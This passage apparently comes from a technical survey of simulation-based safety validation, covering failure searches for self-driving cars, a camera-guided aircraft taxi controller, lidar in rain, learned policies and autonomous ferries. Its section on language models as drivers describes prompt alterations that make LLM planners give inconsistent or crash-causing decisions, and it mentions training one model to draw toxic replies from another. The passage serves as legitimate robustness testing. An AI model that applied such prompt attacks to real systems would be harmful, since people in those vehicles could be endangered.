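*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* handles scenes with many vehicles by considering two vehicles at a time. The tested car turns left onto a road where other cars have the right of way. The method first uses dynamic programming to compute v(s), the probability of failure from each state s. This probability is 1 after a collision and 0 after a safe finish. For every other state, it is the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by the likelihood of the disturbances that lead to them.

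The sampler then chooses each disturbance x with probability p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s), where s′ is the state that x leads to. Suppose driving normally has a probability of 0.976 and leads to a state where failure has a probability of 0.001. Switching on a misleading turn signal has a probability of 0.001 and leads to a state where failure has a probability of 0.9. The products p(x | s) × v(s′) are 0.00098 and 0.0009, so if these were the only options, the sampler would pick the misleading signal almost half the time.

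Each vehicle has 900 possible states, given 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off. A pair of vehicles has 810,000, which a computer can handle, but five vehicles have about 6 × 10¹⁴. The method therefore pairs the tested car with each of the four others and solves each pair separately. A neural network then estimates the failure probability of the full scene as a weighted average of the four answers and a fifth estimate of its own, which it learns from runs of the full simulator.

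The fifth estimate is essential. If each of two cars independently has a 10% chance of causing a collision, the chance that at least one does is 19%, but any weighted average of the two chances is 10%. Pairwise estimates also miss crashes that only happen with three vehicles. In another crash that Feng and colleagues generated, the tested car changed lanes to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit a third vehicle beside it.

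The tests with two and five cars compared the method with three simpler ways of choosing disturbances:

| Method | Failures, two cars | Log-likelihood per step | Failures, five cars | Log-likelihood per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
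| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

In the five-car scene, the method finds failures about 200 times as often as random simulation. In theory, with exact values of v, every run from a start that allows a collision would fail, and the failures from any given start would be as likely as those from random simulation. The method probably falls short of this because the grid is coarse, the recombination is approximate and, in the two-car tests, some starts allow no collision.

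To shrink the search, the method also lets only one car deviate from normal driving at each step. This cuts the combinations for four cars with seven options each from 2,401 to 28. The restriction excludes little of importance here, because two drivers rarely deviate in the same 0.18 seconds.

### Traffic that tries to cause a crash

Many recent driving tests leave likelihood out of the search. *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles in multi-lane roads* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2024) tests a car that can change lanes as well as speed up and brake. The solver controls up to six vehicles around it. The reward depends on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. A second term rewards keeping the surrounding vehicles clear of one another.

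Unlike the standard reward, this gives the solver guidance at every step. Trinh and colleagues report that their method outperformed an existing version of adaptive stress testing at finding crashes with complex manoeuvres. But the reward averages the threat over all the neighbouring cars before taking the logarithm. One car about to hit the tested car while five others pose no threat scores log(1/6), or about −1.8. Six cars that are each at twice the critical time to collision score log(1/2), or about −0.7. Until a crash happens, the reward therefore favours several moderate threats over one serious threat.

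Trinh and colleagues call their method adaptive stress testing, but it has no model of how likely each disturbance is, so it does not look for the most likely failure. Keeping the other vehicles clear of one another rules out some unrealistic traffic, but it does not penalize a sudden stop in front of the tested car more than gentle braking.

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained an attacking vehicle to cause an accident among the cars behind it while staying safe itself. They compared it with the cross-entropy method over 1,000 runs:

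| Scene | Method | Failures found | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| Single lane | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |
| Several lanes | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 |

Reinforcement learning found more failures per run on the multi-lane road, but the cross-entropy method took less computing time per failure there too, about 19 seconds compared with 47. Reinforcement learning covered the range of failures better in the single lane, but on the multi-lane road it did better on one measure of coverage and worse on the other.

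The attacker's reward includes success, forward progress and speed, but not likelihood. Chang and colleagues checked realism afterwards by measuring how much the attacker's driving differed from an ordinary driver's, using features such as the share of hard accelerations. They concluded that reinforcement learning found more realistic failures. The evidence is thin, because on the multi-lane road the difference was 0.009 for reinforcement learning and 0.087 for cross-entropy, and the standard deviations, 0.171 and 0.15, were larger than the gap between the two methods.

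Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, let the tester set how aggressive the other vehicle is. At low intensity, its reward is mostly for driving efficiently. At high intensity, it is mostly for getting in the tested car's way. They trained it at five levels and tested three driving programs at an intersection without traffic lights. The table shows how often each program completed its trip:

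| Driving program | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 98% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network | 62% | 46% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network with memory | 70% | 76% | 66% | 0% | 2% |

Guo and colleagues concluded that the network with memory was the most robust, but the program with fixed rules did better at each of the first three levels. At the mildest level, the network with memory collided in 30% of runs, compared with 2% for the fixed rules.

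The intensity scale doesn't rise smoothly. The other vehicle loses a point for a collision at levels 1 and 2 but gains one from level 3 upwards, so some of the jump in crashes after level 2 comes from this switch. At level 5, the other vehicle nearly stops in the tested car's path. The scale helps to compare driving programs, but an engineer can't estimate risk from these results without knowing how many real drivers behave as they do at each level.

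Dynasto filters out crashes that the other vehicle caused unfairly. Its rules, based on the highway testing standard ISO 34502, reject a crash if the other vehicle cut in or braked closer than a safe distance, or accelerated into the tested car from behind. For two cars at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres, a fifth of what the two-second rule requires, so a crash caused by someone cutting in 11 metres ahead counts as valid. The rules only sort crashes into valid and invalid, so a valid crash that happens somewhere every week earns the same bonus as one that has never happened.

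### Keeping the natural probabilities

Feng and colleagues used their crash-seeking network only as a preliminary step. Their main method uses the probability of each manoeuvre in recorded driving to estimate how often the tested car would crash in ordinary traffic.

Almost all the simulated vehicles drive as the recorded drivers did. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The method then weights each crash as in importance sampling.

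Training such a network is difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful, which makes it hard to learn from the few useful moments. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful steps and connects the critical ones. In the warm-up, this discarded 99.3% of the steps. The network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps did not.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of 400-metre runs in natural traffic and in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic. To estimate the natural crash rate, each crash with the trained traffic was therefore given an average weight of about 1/20,000. Reaching the target precision took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million. The types and severities of the crashes also matched those in natural traffic, so the method had not missed a common kind of crash. An earlier design,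 which collected its training data using the network being trained, underestimated the crash rate.

They also put a real car on two test tracks, with simulated vehicles fed into its software, and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. With natural traffic, this would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track. That is too many to drive as a check, so confidence in the track figures depends on the checks in simulation.

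### Where the drivers' behaviour comes from

The method that splits scenes into pairs uses probabilities that its developers set by hand because they had no driving data. One way to check them is to calculate how often each deviation would happen in an hour of driving. An hour has 20,000 steps of 0.18 seconds, so with a probability of 0.001 per step, every driver would flip the turn signal for no reason 20 times an hour on average, and brake hard for no reason just as often.

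The model also treats each time step as independent, which distorts the ranking of crashes. A turn signal stays on after one disturbance of probability 0.001. Braking hard for about a second takes six such disturbances, with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸, even though a real driver who starts to brake hard will usually continue. Misleading turn signals caused the example crash in the five-car scene and the most likely failure in the later search for rules, which used the same probabilities. The fault in the car is worth fixing, but it ranks first largely because of the model.

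Recorded driving is a better source. *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from CCAT, a research centre that helped fund the work by Feng and colleagues, describes sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record the type, speed and direction of each road user. Such data show what drivers commonly do there but contain few examples of the rare manoeuvres that lead to crashes. If a manoeuvre appears three times in a dataset, its true frequency could plausibly be between a fifth of the estimate and three times the estimate. The estimated likelihood of a crash that needs two such manoeuvres could be eight times too low or more than 20 times too high.

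A model can also omit causes of crashes. The simulated highway car crashed about 0.64 times per million miles, a third of the rate that Feng and colleagues give for average US drivers. Some of the difference may be because the US figure covers all kinds of road. But the simulation had no bad weather and included only moving vehicles and the shape of the road. The estimated crash rate is unbiased for the simulated traffic, where a crash that depends on ice or a broken-down lorry has zero probability.

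## Neural-network controllers that steer from camera images

In the searches described so far, the solver chose a few numbers at each step, or one seed that determined them. When a controller steers from camera images, the solver has far more choices because it could alter any pixel of any image. Even if each pixel of a 128-pixel image can only get darker, get brighter or stay the same, there are about 10⁶¹ ways to alter the image at every step. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) reduces the choice to one number per step.

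### A runway in 128 pixels

The system under test keeps a simulated Cessna 208B near the centre of a runway as it taxis at 5 metres per second. Once a second, a camera on the right wing takes a picture in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 8 rows of 16 pixels. Each new pixel is the average of the brightest pixels in the block it replaces, which keeps the painted lines visible. The program then shifts the brightness of every pixel by the same amount so that the average is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This cancels any change that brightens or darkens the whole picture evenly.

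A neural network with three hidden layers and 32 units in all estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, d, in metres and its heading error, θ, in degrees. The rudder command is 0.015d + 0.008θ. A run fails if the aircraft goes past the runway's edge, 10 metres from the centre line. Otherwise, the run ends after 200 metres.

Julian and colleagues first tested the controller in 400 ordinary runs under four kinds of cloud cover. The aircraft started up to 5 metres off centre and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds, it was within about a metre of the centre line and 2 degrees of the right heading in every run. With no failures in 400 runs, the failure rate on clean images is below about one in 130 with 95% confidence.

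### Using a proof tool to choose the pixels

Each unit in the network outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which units have positive inputs reduces the whole network to a linear formula. Marabou, a program for proving properties of such networks, uses this to check whether changing each pixel by at most δ can raise the rudder command by at least ε. It either returns a set of pixel changes that does this or proves that none exists.

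The most damaging change for a given δ is the one with the largest ε. To find it, Julian and colleagues ran ten queries at once with evenly spaced values of ε. Each round narrows the range of possible values to one eleventh of its width, and the program stops once the range is no wider than 0.003. An error of 0.003 in the rudder command corresponds to an error of 20 centimetres in the network's estimate of position.

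The solver therefore chooses only δ and whether to push the rudder command up or down. Marabou computes the 128 pixel changes. Julian and colleagues assign each choice a likelihood using a normal distribution centred on zero, so a larger δ is less likely, and the rest of the reward has the standard form. They don't give the standard deviation, but their published scores imply 0.01.

This scheme works with a black-box simulator, but Marabou needs the controller network's weights, so a tester who has only compiled software could not use it.

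### How much change it took

Most of the searches used tree search and started near the centre line. With two choices per step, the solver can only push fully one way or the other.

| Choices per step | Largest pixel change | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | no failure | |
| 2 | 0.027 | no failure | |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
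| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 35 | −215.9 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 35 | −213.9 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |

A change of 0.028 is about seven grey levels out of the 256 in an ordinary image file. The search found no failure at 0.027, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

In the last three rows, the solver did not find the most likely failure. With three choices (full push either way, or no change), it can still take every path available with two, so the most likely failure must score at least −147.9. The failure tree search found scored −215.9. Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each choice, did better with six choices (−166.7) and worse with two (−197.2). It took 24 to 36 hours, compared with one to six for tree search, but the trained network can start from any position.

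The ranking in the table also depends on units. The scores use δ in standard deviations. If δ were in pixel brightness, each step would score 4.6 points more. The 26-step failure would then score −6 and the 11-step one −47, so the gentle, slow failure would rank as the most likely.

The failures differ with the size of the change. At 0.040, a constant push to the left takes the aircraft off the runway. At 0.035, that push isn't enough, so the solver first turns the aircraft right, then swings it sharply left. With six choices, the aircraft weaves back and forth across the centre line until it has enough momentum to leave the runway.

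The altered images show why the network steered wrongly. The changes darken the thin lines at the runway's edges until they are hard to see, and the aircraft crosses the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes, where the same pixel change has a much larger effect on the rudder. Julian and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the aircraft at different points along the runway, and it reached the edge only when it crossed between dashes. Engineers can respond by training the network on more images of the gaps, or by adding a second camera on the left wing, as Julian and colleagues propose.

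Random noise had far less effect. At each step, the test applied whichever of 5,000 random changes, with a limit of 0.035, moved the rudder most. Finding that change took about as long as running Marabou, and the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centre line. This is expected, because random changes to 128 pixels mostly cancel out. If every pixel mattered equally, the best of 5,000 random changes would move the rudder only about a fifth as far as a change that pushed every pixel the right way.

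### What is a likely image?

The penalty for a disturbance depends only on its largest pixel change, which is a poor measure of how often it would occur in camera images. If each pixel had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest change among the 128 pixels would be 0.028 or more in about half of all images, so the size of the disturbance that caused the failure is ordinary. Its pattern is very unlikely, because the worst disturbance usually pushes nearly every pixel in the direction that misleads the network, and the chance that 128 independent errors all have the required signs is about one in 3 × 10³⁸.

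Camera images also contain disturbances that are nearly impossible under this model. If a shadow darkens a quarter of the image by 0.1, the change is ten standard deviations and carries a penalty of 50 points per step, so ten seconds of shadow adds up to about five times the penalty for the whole 11-step failure. Shadows fall on runways every sunny day. They also stay in place from one image to the next, while successive images are independent under the model. Skid marks, puddles and dirt on the lens also change many neighbouring pixels together and persist across images.

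The taxi result is therefore better read as a measure of sensitivity than as a most likely failure. It shows how small a coordinated change is enough to take the aircraft off the runway, and where on the runway the controller is weakest.

### Proving safety over generated images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried to prove that the same taxi controller, with a different steering formula, was safe. They argued that adding noise to images leaves out changes such as lighting and skid marks, so they trained a second neural network, the generator, to draw the images instead. Given the aircraft's position and heading and two extra numbers, the generator produces an image like those in a set of 10,000 from the simulator. The extra numbers represent whatever else varies, such as how much of a centre-line dash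 is in view.

Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which is small enough to analyse. The proof has three steps:

1. The program divides all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering commands that any generated image could cause.
2. From these, the program works out every cell the aircraft could be in one step later, rounding outwards so that it never leaves one out.
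3. It marks the cells off the runway as unsafe, then works backwards and marks every cell from which the aircraft might reach them.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell is certain to stay on the runway, and the unmarked cells cover every position on the runway as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells are inconclusive, because rounding outwards can include moves that would never happen. Katz and colleagues also showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading gets near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

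The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. These presumably don't include the altered images that drove the aircraft off the runway, so the two results can both be true. To see how much the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This measure showed that an earlier version of the generator drew almost nothing but gaps between dashes. It can't show what is missing from the training images themselves, which came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work, so the proof doesn't cover most of the lighting changes that they said noise fails to capture.

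A search can give an engineer a failure to study, but finding none does not prove that the controller is safe. The proof method can show conclusively that a cell is safe for the images the generator can produce, but a cell it marks unsafe may be a false alarm. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by allowing noise on top of each generated image. Neither method estimates how often the controller would fail on a real runway.

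### Rain on a laser scanner

For some sensors, physical models can give the probability of a disturbance. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and outputs a cloud of points in space. Rain removes some points, shifts others and adds false ones where the light bounces off drops. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) used an existing rain simulator that draws these effects from physical distributions, and changed it to accept a seed and return the log-likelihood of each draw.

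The system under test was a chain of three programs that detect vehicles, track them and predict where they will go. A failure was an error in the system's tracking or prediction, even if nothing happened on the road as a result. A tracking failure meant the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure meant the system's five most confident forecasts all ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. Errors that also occurred without rain did not count. The scenes were 123 recordings of real driving in clear weather, each 20 seconds long.

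Tree search and random search each had up to 2,000 runs per scene:

| Failures counted | Rain | Random search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and prediction | 5–15 mm per hour | 22.1% of scenes | 31.7% |
| Tracking and prediction | 20–40 mm per hour | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| Prediction only | 5–15 mm per hour | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Tree search also found more likely prediction failures than random search did. It took 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random search, so equal computing time would have narrowed the gap a little. When both tracking and prediction failures counted, every failure was in tracking, because the system has to track a vehicle before it can predict its path.

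In one scene, the car is waiting at a light when the vehicle to its left pulls away straight ahead. The rain makes that vehicle appear to turn right, across the car's path, which could cause the car to brake hard for no reason. The recordings don't show whether it would, because the car in them does not react to the programs' output.

Delecki and colleagues also ran an attack algorithm that uses the detector's internals to find and delete the lidar points it relies on most. It found failures in 69.1% of scenes, but rain doesn't remove points that selectively. They also ran a simpler test on a single turning car. Each lidar point on the car had a 10% chance of disappearing at each step, so removing a point made a path nine times less likely than keeping it. The attack deleted 112 points, and the detector never detected the car. Tree search removed no points until the third step, then removed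 15, after which the system estimated that the car was facing almost the opposite way.

The likelihood accounts for how the rain affects the laser but not for how often 40 millimetres falls in an hour. To compare failures across rain rates, a tester would have to add weather records.

### Learned policies without cameras

The likelihood is easier to define when a learned controller takes a few numbers as input instead of camera images. In their 2020 formulation, Koren and colleagues describe a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that moves a cart to balance a pole. The only disturbance is an extra sideways force on the cart at each step, scored by its log density. The run fails if the pole tilts too far or the cart travels too far from its start. A run that ends without failure loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 times its normalised distance from failure. They give this example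 to show how to set up a problem and report no results for it.

Many recent tests of learned policies vary only the starting state and then let the policy run undisturbed. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) begins with the starting states that a person would expect to be hardest, such as a cart already moving fast near the end of its track. Later tests fill the largest gaps left by earlier ones. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

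| Task | Random tests | Hardest starts first |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 491.5 | 62.65 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 532.8 | 70.15 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2,177.1 | 444.3 |
| Walking with a humanoid robot | 1,261.3 | 524.9 |

Every successful pole-balancing run earns the same reward, so the reward gives no guidance to tools that search for low rewards. The three tools of this kind in the comparison needed between 1,616 and 2,341 tests on average, more than random choice. On the hill, the reward did guide the search towards failures. These lay partway up the slope, although Lin and colleagues had guessed that the hardest start was at rest in the valley. The fuzzing tool MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests there, but that figure appears to leave out the 2,000 runs it needs beforehand.

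Guessing which starts are difficult takes a person almost no effort, and the failures of policies trained by different algorithms tended to cluster in the same places. But the method ignores how likely each start is. It goes straight to the corners of the permitted range, so the first failure it finds may come from a start that hardly ever occurs. Adaptive stress testing could use the pole's tilt as a miss distance where the reward gives no guidance.

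In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a surrogate network on a different version of the policy to predict the probability of failure from the start of a run. The tester draws starts from the natural distribution and keeps mostly those that the surrogate flags as dangerous, plus a small share chosen at random. The researchers then retrain the surrogate on the results to match the policy under test. In a game where three predators chase one prey, the share of flagged starts that failed rose from 6% to 25% over 150,000 tests. The surrogate also became more selective, and the share of all failures that it flagged fell from 56% to 24%.

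When fewer tests can be run, Yang and colleagues blend three fixed surrogates and adjust only their weights. After 10,000 tests, the blend ranked dangerous starts better than the retrained network did in all three environments. This comparison favors the blend, because one of the three surrogates had learned from the policy under test, and the weights mostly moved towards it. A tester would not have such a surrogate for a new policy.

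When a supplier provides only a policy's outputs, a buyer can still measure its failure rate under random noise. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) disturb both the policy's readings and its actions, count a run as failed if it misses its goal or breaks a safety limit, and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. They repeat this over a grid of noise levels to map where the policy is acceptable. Forty-five runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. The taxi controller would probably pass such a test with pixel noise, since even the worst of 5,000 random images left it on the runway. The certificate would be correct for random noise, but the buyer would get no warning of the gap between the dashes.

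### Language models as drivers

A driving program can also take its observations as text. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, gave language models a written description of a simulated highway and asked them to change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, slow down or do nothing. The search freezes the traffic at one moment and alters the description. It can:

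- tell the model to drive conservatively or aggressively;
- leave out the positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes of the vehicles;
- add sensor noise;
- shuffle the order of the details;
- remove the worked examples from the prompt.

At least one kind of sensor reading has to remain, which leaves 240 combinations. For each one it reaches, the solver, again a tree search, gets five decisions from the model and scores them. One type of score is high when the decisions disagree, and the other is high when they earn a poor driving reward, for example by causing a crash. After each alteration, the solver receives the change in the score. These changes add up to the score of the final combination, regardless of the order of the alterations.

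The search has no likelihood term and does not penalise losing all but one sensor, so it finds the most confusing prompt, whether or not that prompt is plausible. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could penalise the loss of sensors that rarely fail.

The search ran on 20 frozen scenes. The table gives the share of combinations for which the five decisions included at least three different actions when the solver maximised one of the disagreement scores.

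| Model | Search of the whole space | Search of about 60 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 60% | 61–63% |
| Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) | 52% | 49–51% |
| Qwen 3.0 (8 billion) | 24% | 20% |

Chakraborty and colleagues reasonably conclude that a small search can substitute for a full one, but 60 combinations picked at random would on average contain the same share of confusing prompts as all 240. The figures don't show that the tree search steered towards confusing prompts. A tester can try all 240 combinations, which Chakraborty and colleagues estimate would take 24,000 answers for 20 scenes and could cost more than $100.

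Disagreement is also a loose definition of failure. A model that wavers between slowing down and staying in lane may be safe either way, while one that always accelerates into the car ahead shows no disagreement. The driving reward is closer to what a tester cares about, but it covers only one step in a frozen scene, and the search does not control the other vehicles. Chakraborty and colleagues caused crashes when they used the worst prompts in complete drives with Qwen, but not consistently, because the new scenes often differed from the 20 they had searched.

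*ICR-Drive* (2026) rephrases the instruction given to a language-driven car while keeping the road scene fixed. A language model is a natural disturbance model for text because it assigns a probability to any sentence. Chakraborty and colleagues point to ASTPrompter, which uses adaptive stress testing to train one language model to elicit toxic replies from another with prompts that are probable text. The same idea could rank rephrased driving instructions by probability, and the sensors' failure rates could supply probabilities for the missing readings.

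## Ships that try to force a collision

The tests of language models as drivers froze the traffic and altered the description that the model read. Researchers testing collision avoidance at sea have mostly left the tested system's input unaltered and had a solver steer the surrounding vessels. A vessel steered to hit another often succeeds, so much of their work has gone into making the other vessels behave like real traffic.

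### Boats that ram a ferry

Hjelmeland, Eriksen and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System*, tested a small autonomous passenger ferry against another vessel. The solver set that vessel's forward, sideways and turning accelerations at fixed intervals. It found collisions, but the ferry's software was not responsible for most of the early ones. Hjelmeland and colleagues reformulated the search in four ways to get more relevant failures, then clustered the results. Sitorus and colleagues later pointed out that a vessel given new accelerations so often can follow a jerky, unrealistic path or keep turning towards its target.

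In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* (2024), Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested software from the milliAmpere 2, a ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim in 2022. The ferry's planner changes its speed but never its course. Once a second, the solver gave each of the other boats a speed and heading to aim for. In most of the first failures, a boat rammed the stationary ferry, so the researchers then counted a collision only if the ferry was moving.

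A moving ferry isn't necessarily at fault either. In one published failure, a boat travelling west turns south towards the ferry seven seconds before the collision, at about 4.6 metres per second. The ferry's top speed is 1.2 metres per second, so choosing a different speed in those seven seconds would have changed its final position by at most seven metres. The boat's collision zone is 45 metres wide.

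The reward included the log-likelihood of the boat's headings, which were drawn each second from a bell curve centred on its initial heading. A boat that turns 40 degrees and holds its new course therefore gets the same penalty each second as one that keeps swinging between 40 degrees left and 40 degrees right. Including a likelihood doesn't produce realistic steering if the disturbance model treats the two as equally likely.

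### Choosing waypoints

In 2025, Sitorus and Rokseth gave the solver much less control. Its ship follows a route of waypoints on autopilot, and the solver chooses a new waypoint only when the ship gets close to the current one. They called the method event-based because the timing of decisions depends on the ship's progress, not the clock. With a single adversary ship, the method found near-collisions but no collision.

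Sitorus and colleagues added a second adversary in 2026. All three ships start on straight routes, and the tested ship travels at 6 knots. After 250 seconds, the solver sets a waypoint for each adversary by choosing the length of its next leg and a direction up to 30 degrees to either side. It sets another when that ship comes within 300 metres of the waypoint. If the chosen leg is longer than the rest of the route, the ship heads for its destination instead. Each adversary gets at most five new waypoints, so a run has at most ten decisions, whereas setting accelerations every second would take 5,400 decisions per ship in a 90-minute encounter.

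The method is supposed to move each ship towards its destination with every waypoint, but the formula as printed measures the angle from the previous leg, not from the original route. Five 30-degree turns in the same direction would add up to 150 degrees and leave the ship heading mostly backwards.

The two adversaries rarely reach their waypoints at the same time, but the solver's network always outputs an angle and a length for both. The simulator ignores the numbers for a ship that is still on its way. To indicate which numbers will be used, Sitorus and colleagues add a mask to the network's inputs, with a 1 for each ship that needs a waypoint and a 0 for each one that doesn't. Training still treats the ignored numbers as if they had affected what happens next, which adds noise. Leaving them out of the policy-gradient update would avoid this.

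### A ship made of separate models

The tested ship is a co-simulation, a set of separately built models joined only through their inputs and outputs. One model computes the motion of the hull, and others represent the engine, rudder, autopilot, speed control, wind, current and collision avoidance. The models run independently and exchange values at fixed times. For example, the rudder model passes the rudder force to the hull model. A supplier can provide a model as compiled code, which keeps its design secret.

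Sadjina, Kyllingstad and Skjong, in *Decreasing Risk in the Design of Large Coupled Systems* (2025), explain that testers usually cannot see the internal state of the models in a coupled simulation, and often cannot save or restore it. The common standard for such models, the Functional Mock-up Interface, allows saving and restoring, but only if each model's developers support it. Joining the models also introduces numerical errors that a single program would not have. A search for failures could exploit these errors, so it is worth rerunning a failure with more frequent data exchanges between the models.

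Adaptive stress testing still suits co-simulation because it needs only inputs and outputs. Here the solver has access to the ships' positions, headings and speeds, and the tested ship's throttle and rudder commands, but not to which adversary the collision avoidance system is reacting to.

That system is deliberately simple. It predicts how close each ship will come and when. If a ship is closing in and will come too near too soon, the tested ship cuts its throttle to half and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. When several ships pose a threat, it responds only to the one with the highest risk score until its next check. Sitorus and colleagues knew about this weakness before they started, but they did not run the new method with only one adversary, so it is unclear how many of the collisions depend on the weakness.

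### What the reward contains

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The tested ship collides or strays off its route for too long | 0 |
| The run ends in any other way | A penalty that grows with the logarithm of the final distance between the ships |
| A waypoint turns more or less sharply than the last one | A penalty for the change in angle |
| An adversary can still intercept the tested ship | A bonus for steering towards the interception point |
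| An adversary can no longer intercept it | A penalty based on the closest distance so far |

Each reward is an average over the two adversaries, except for the zero in the first row. The interception bonus has the most weight at the first waypoint, and the smoothness penalty has the most weight at the last.

An adversary can intercept the tested ship after a time t if |r + vt| = ut, where r is the tested ship's position relative to the adversary, v is the tested ship's velocity, and u is the adversary's speed. When the adversary is the slower ship, this equation has a solution only if sin θ ≤ u/|v|, where θ is the angle between the tested ship's course and the line from it to the adversary. An adversary at half the tested ship's speed must therefore be within 30 degrees of the tested ship's course. In some of the test encounters, neither adversary could reach the tested ship.

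The only part of the reward that resembles a likelihood is the smoothness penalty. Sitorus and colleagues take the log density of a bell curve centred on no change in angle, subtract its value at zero, and divide by the difference between its values at zero and at the largest possible change. The width of the bell curve cancels out, which leaves

−(Δ/Δmax)²

where Δ is the change in angle between one waypoint and the next. A tester could make the bell curve ten times wider, to represent crews that change course far more freely, and every reward would stay the same. The penalty also ignores steady turning. If the printed waypoint formula is right, a ship that turns 30 degrees at every waypoint pays nothing after the first.

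The reward therefore discourages irregular steering but does not measure how likely a path is. It assigns no probability to the length of a leg or to a course that leads towards another ship. The standard reward penalises such a course if ships rarely take it, whereas this one gives it a bonus. Sitorus and colleagues start from the usual objective, but their reward favours smooth interceptions. The collisions show that two ships with ordinary-looking routes can defeat this collision avoidance system. However, the collisions cannot be ranked by likelihood, because the search does not account for how unlikely it is that both ships would converge on a third.

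A tester could restore the likelihood using recorded ship tracks, which would show how often crews change course and by how much. This would be easier with waypoints than with second-by-second control, because each course change would be one decision with one probability.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the adversary plausible without using probabilities. It searches for cases in which a learned controller breaks the international rules for avoiding collisions, and requires the adversary to obey its own rules throughout. This excludes deliberate ramming, so any violation found is the tested vessel's fault. The rules apply only once an encounter has begun, so a run without one satisfies them trivially, as in the fourth-gear test of Ernst and colleagues. The search therefore first minimises the distance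 to an encounter, and minimises the robustness of the vessel's response only after one occurs.

### Replaying the past or remembering it

Two moments in a run can look identical to the solver while the hidden state differs, so the searches on ACAS X replayed the seeds that led to each situation. Replay reproduces the state exactly, but it takes time in a slow simulator. *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lytskjold and Mengshoel, 2023) shortened the replay for the Trondheim ferry. After a set number of runs, its tree search fixes the first disturbance as the one it has tried most often, saves the resulting simulator state and continues from it. This requires a simulator that can start from any state, which many co-simulations cannot do. Sadjina and colleagues add that controlling every random number, as seed replay requires, is difficult in practice.

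Choosing seeds can find nearly as many failures as setting the boats' speeds and headings directly. In 50,000 runs with each method, Vatle and colleagues found 4,035 failures with seeds and 4,493 with direct control. They did not compare how likely the failures were, and seeds did badly on that measure at the crosswalk.

Sitorus and colleagues gave their solver a learned memory instead, using a recurrent network as Koren and Kochenderfer did at the crosswalk. The memory is only approximate, but the trained network can handle a new encounter without a new search. To see whether the memory helped, they trained three solvers five times each:

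| Solver | Collisions in 100 encounters, average | Lowest and highest | Days per training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization with memory | 66.8 | 64–69 | 5.4 |
| Proximal policy optimization without memory | 65.2 | 58–71 | 6.0 |
| Soft actor-critic without memory | 51.8 | 43–57 | 7.1 |

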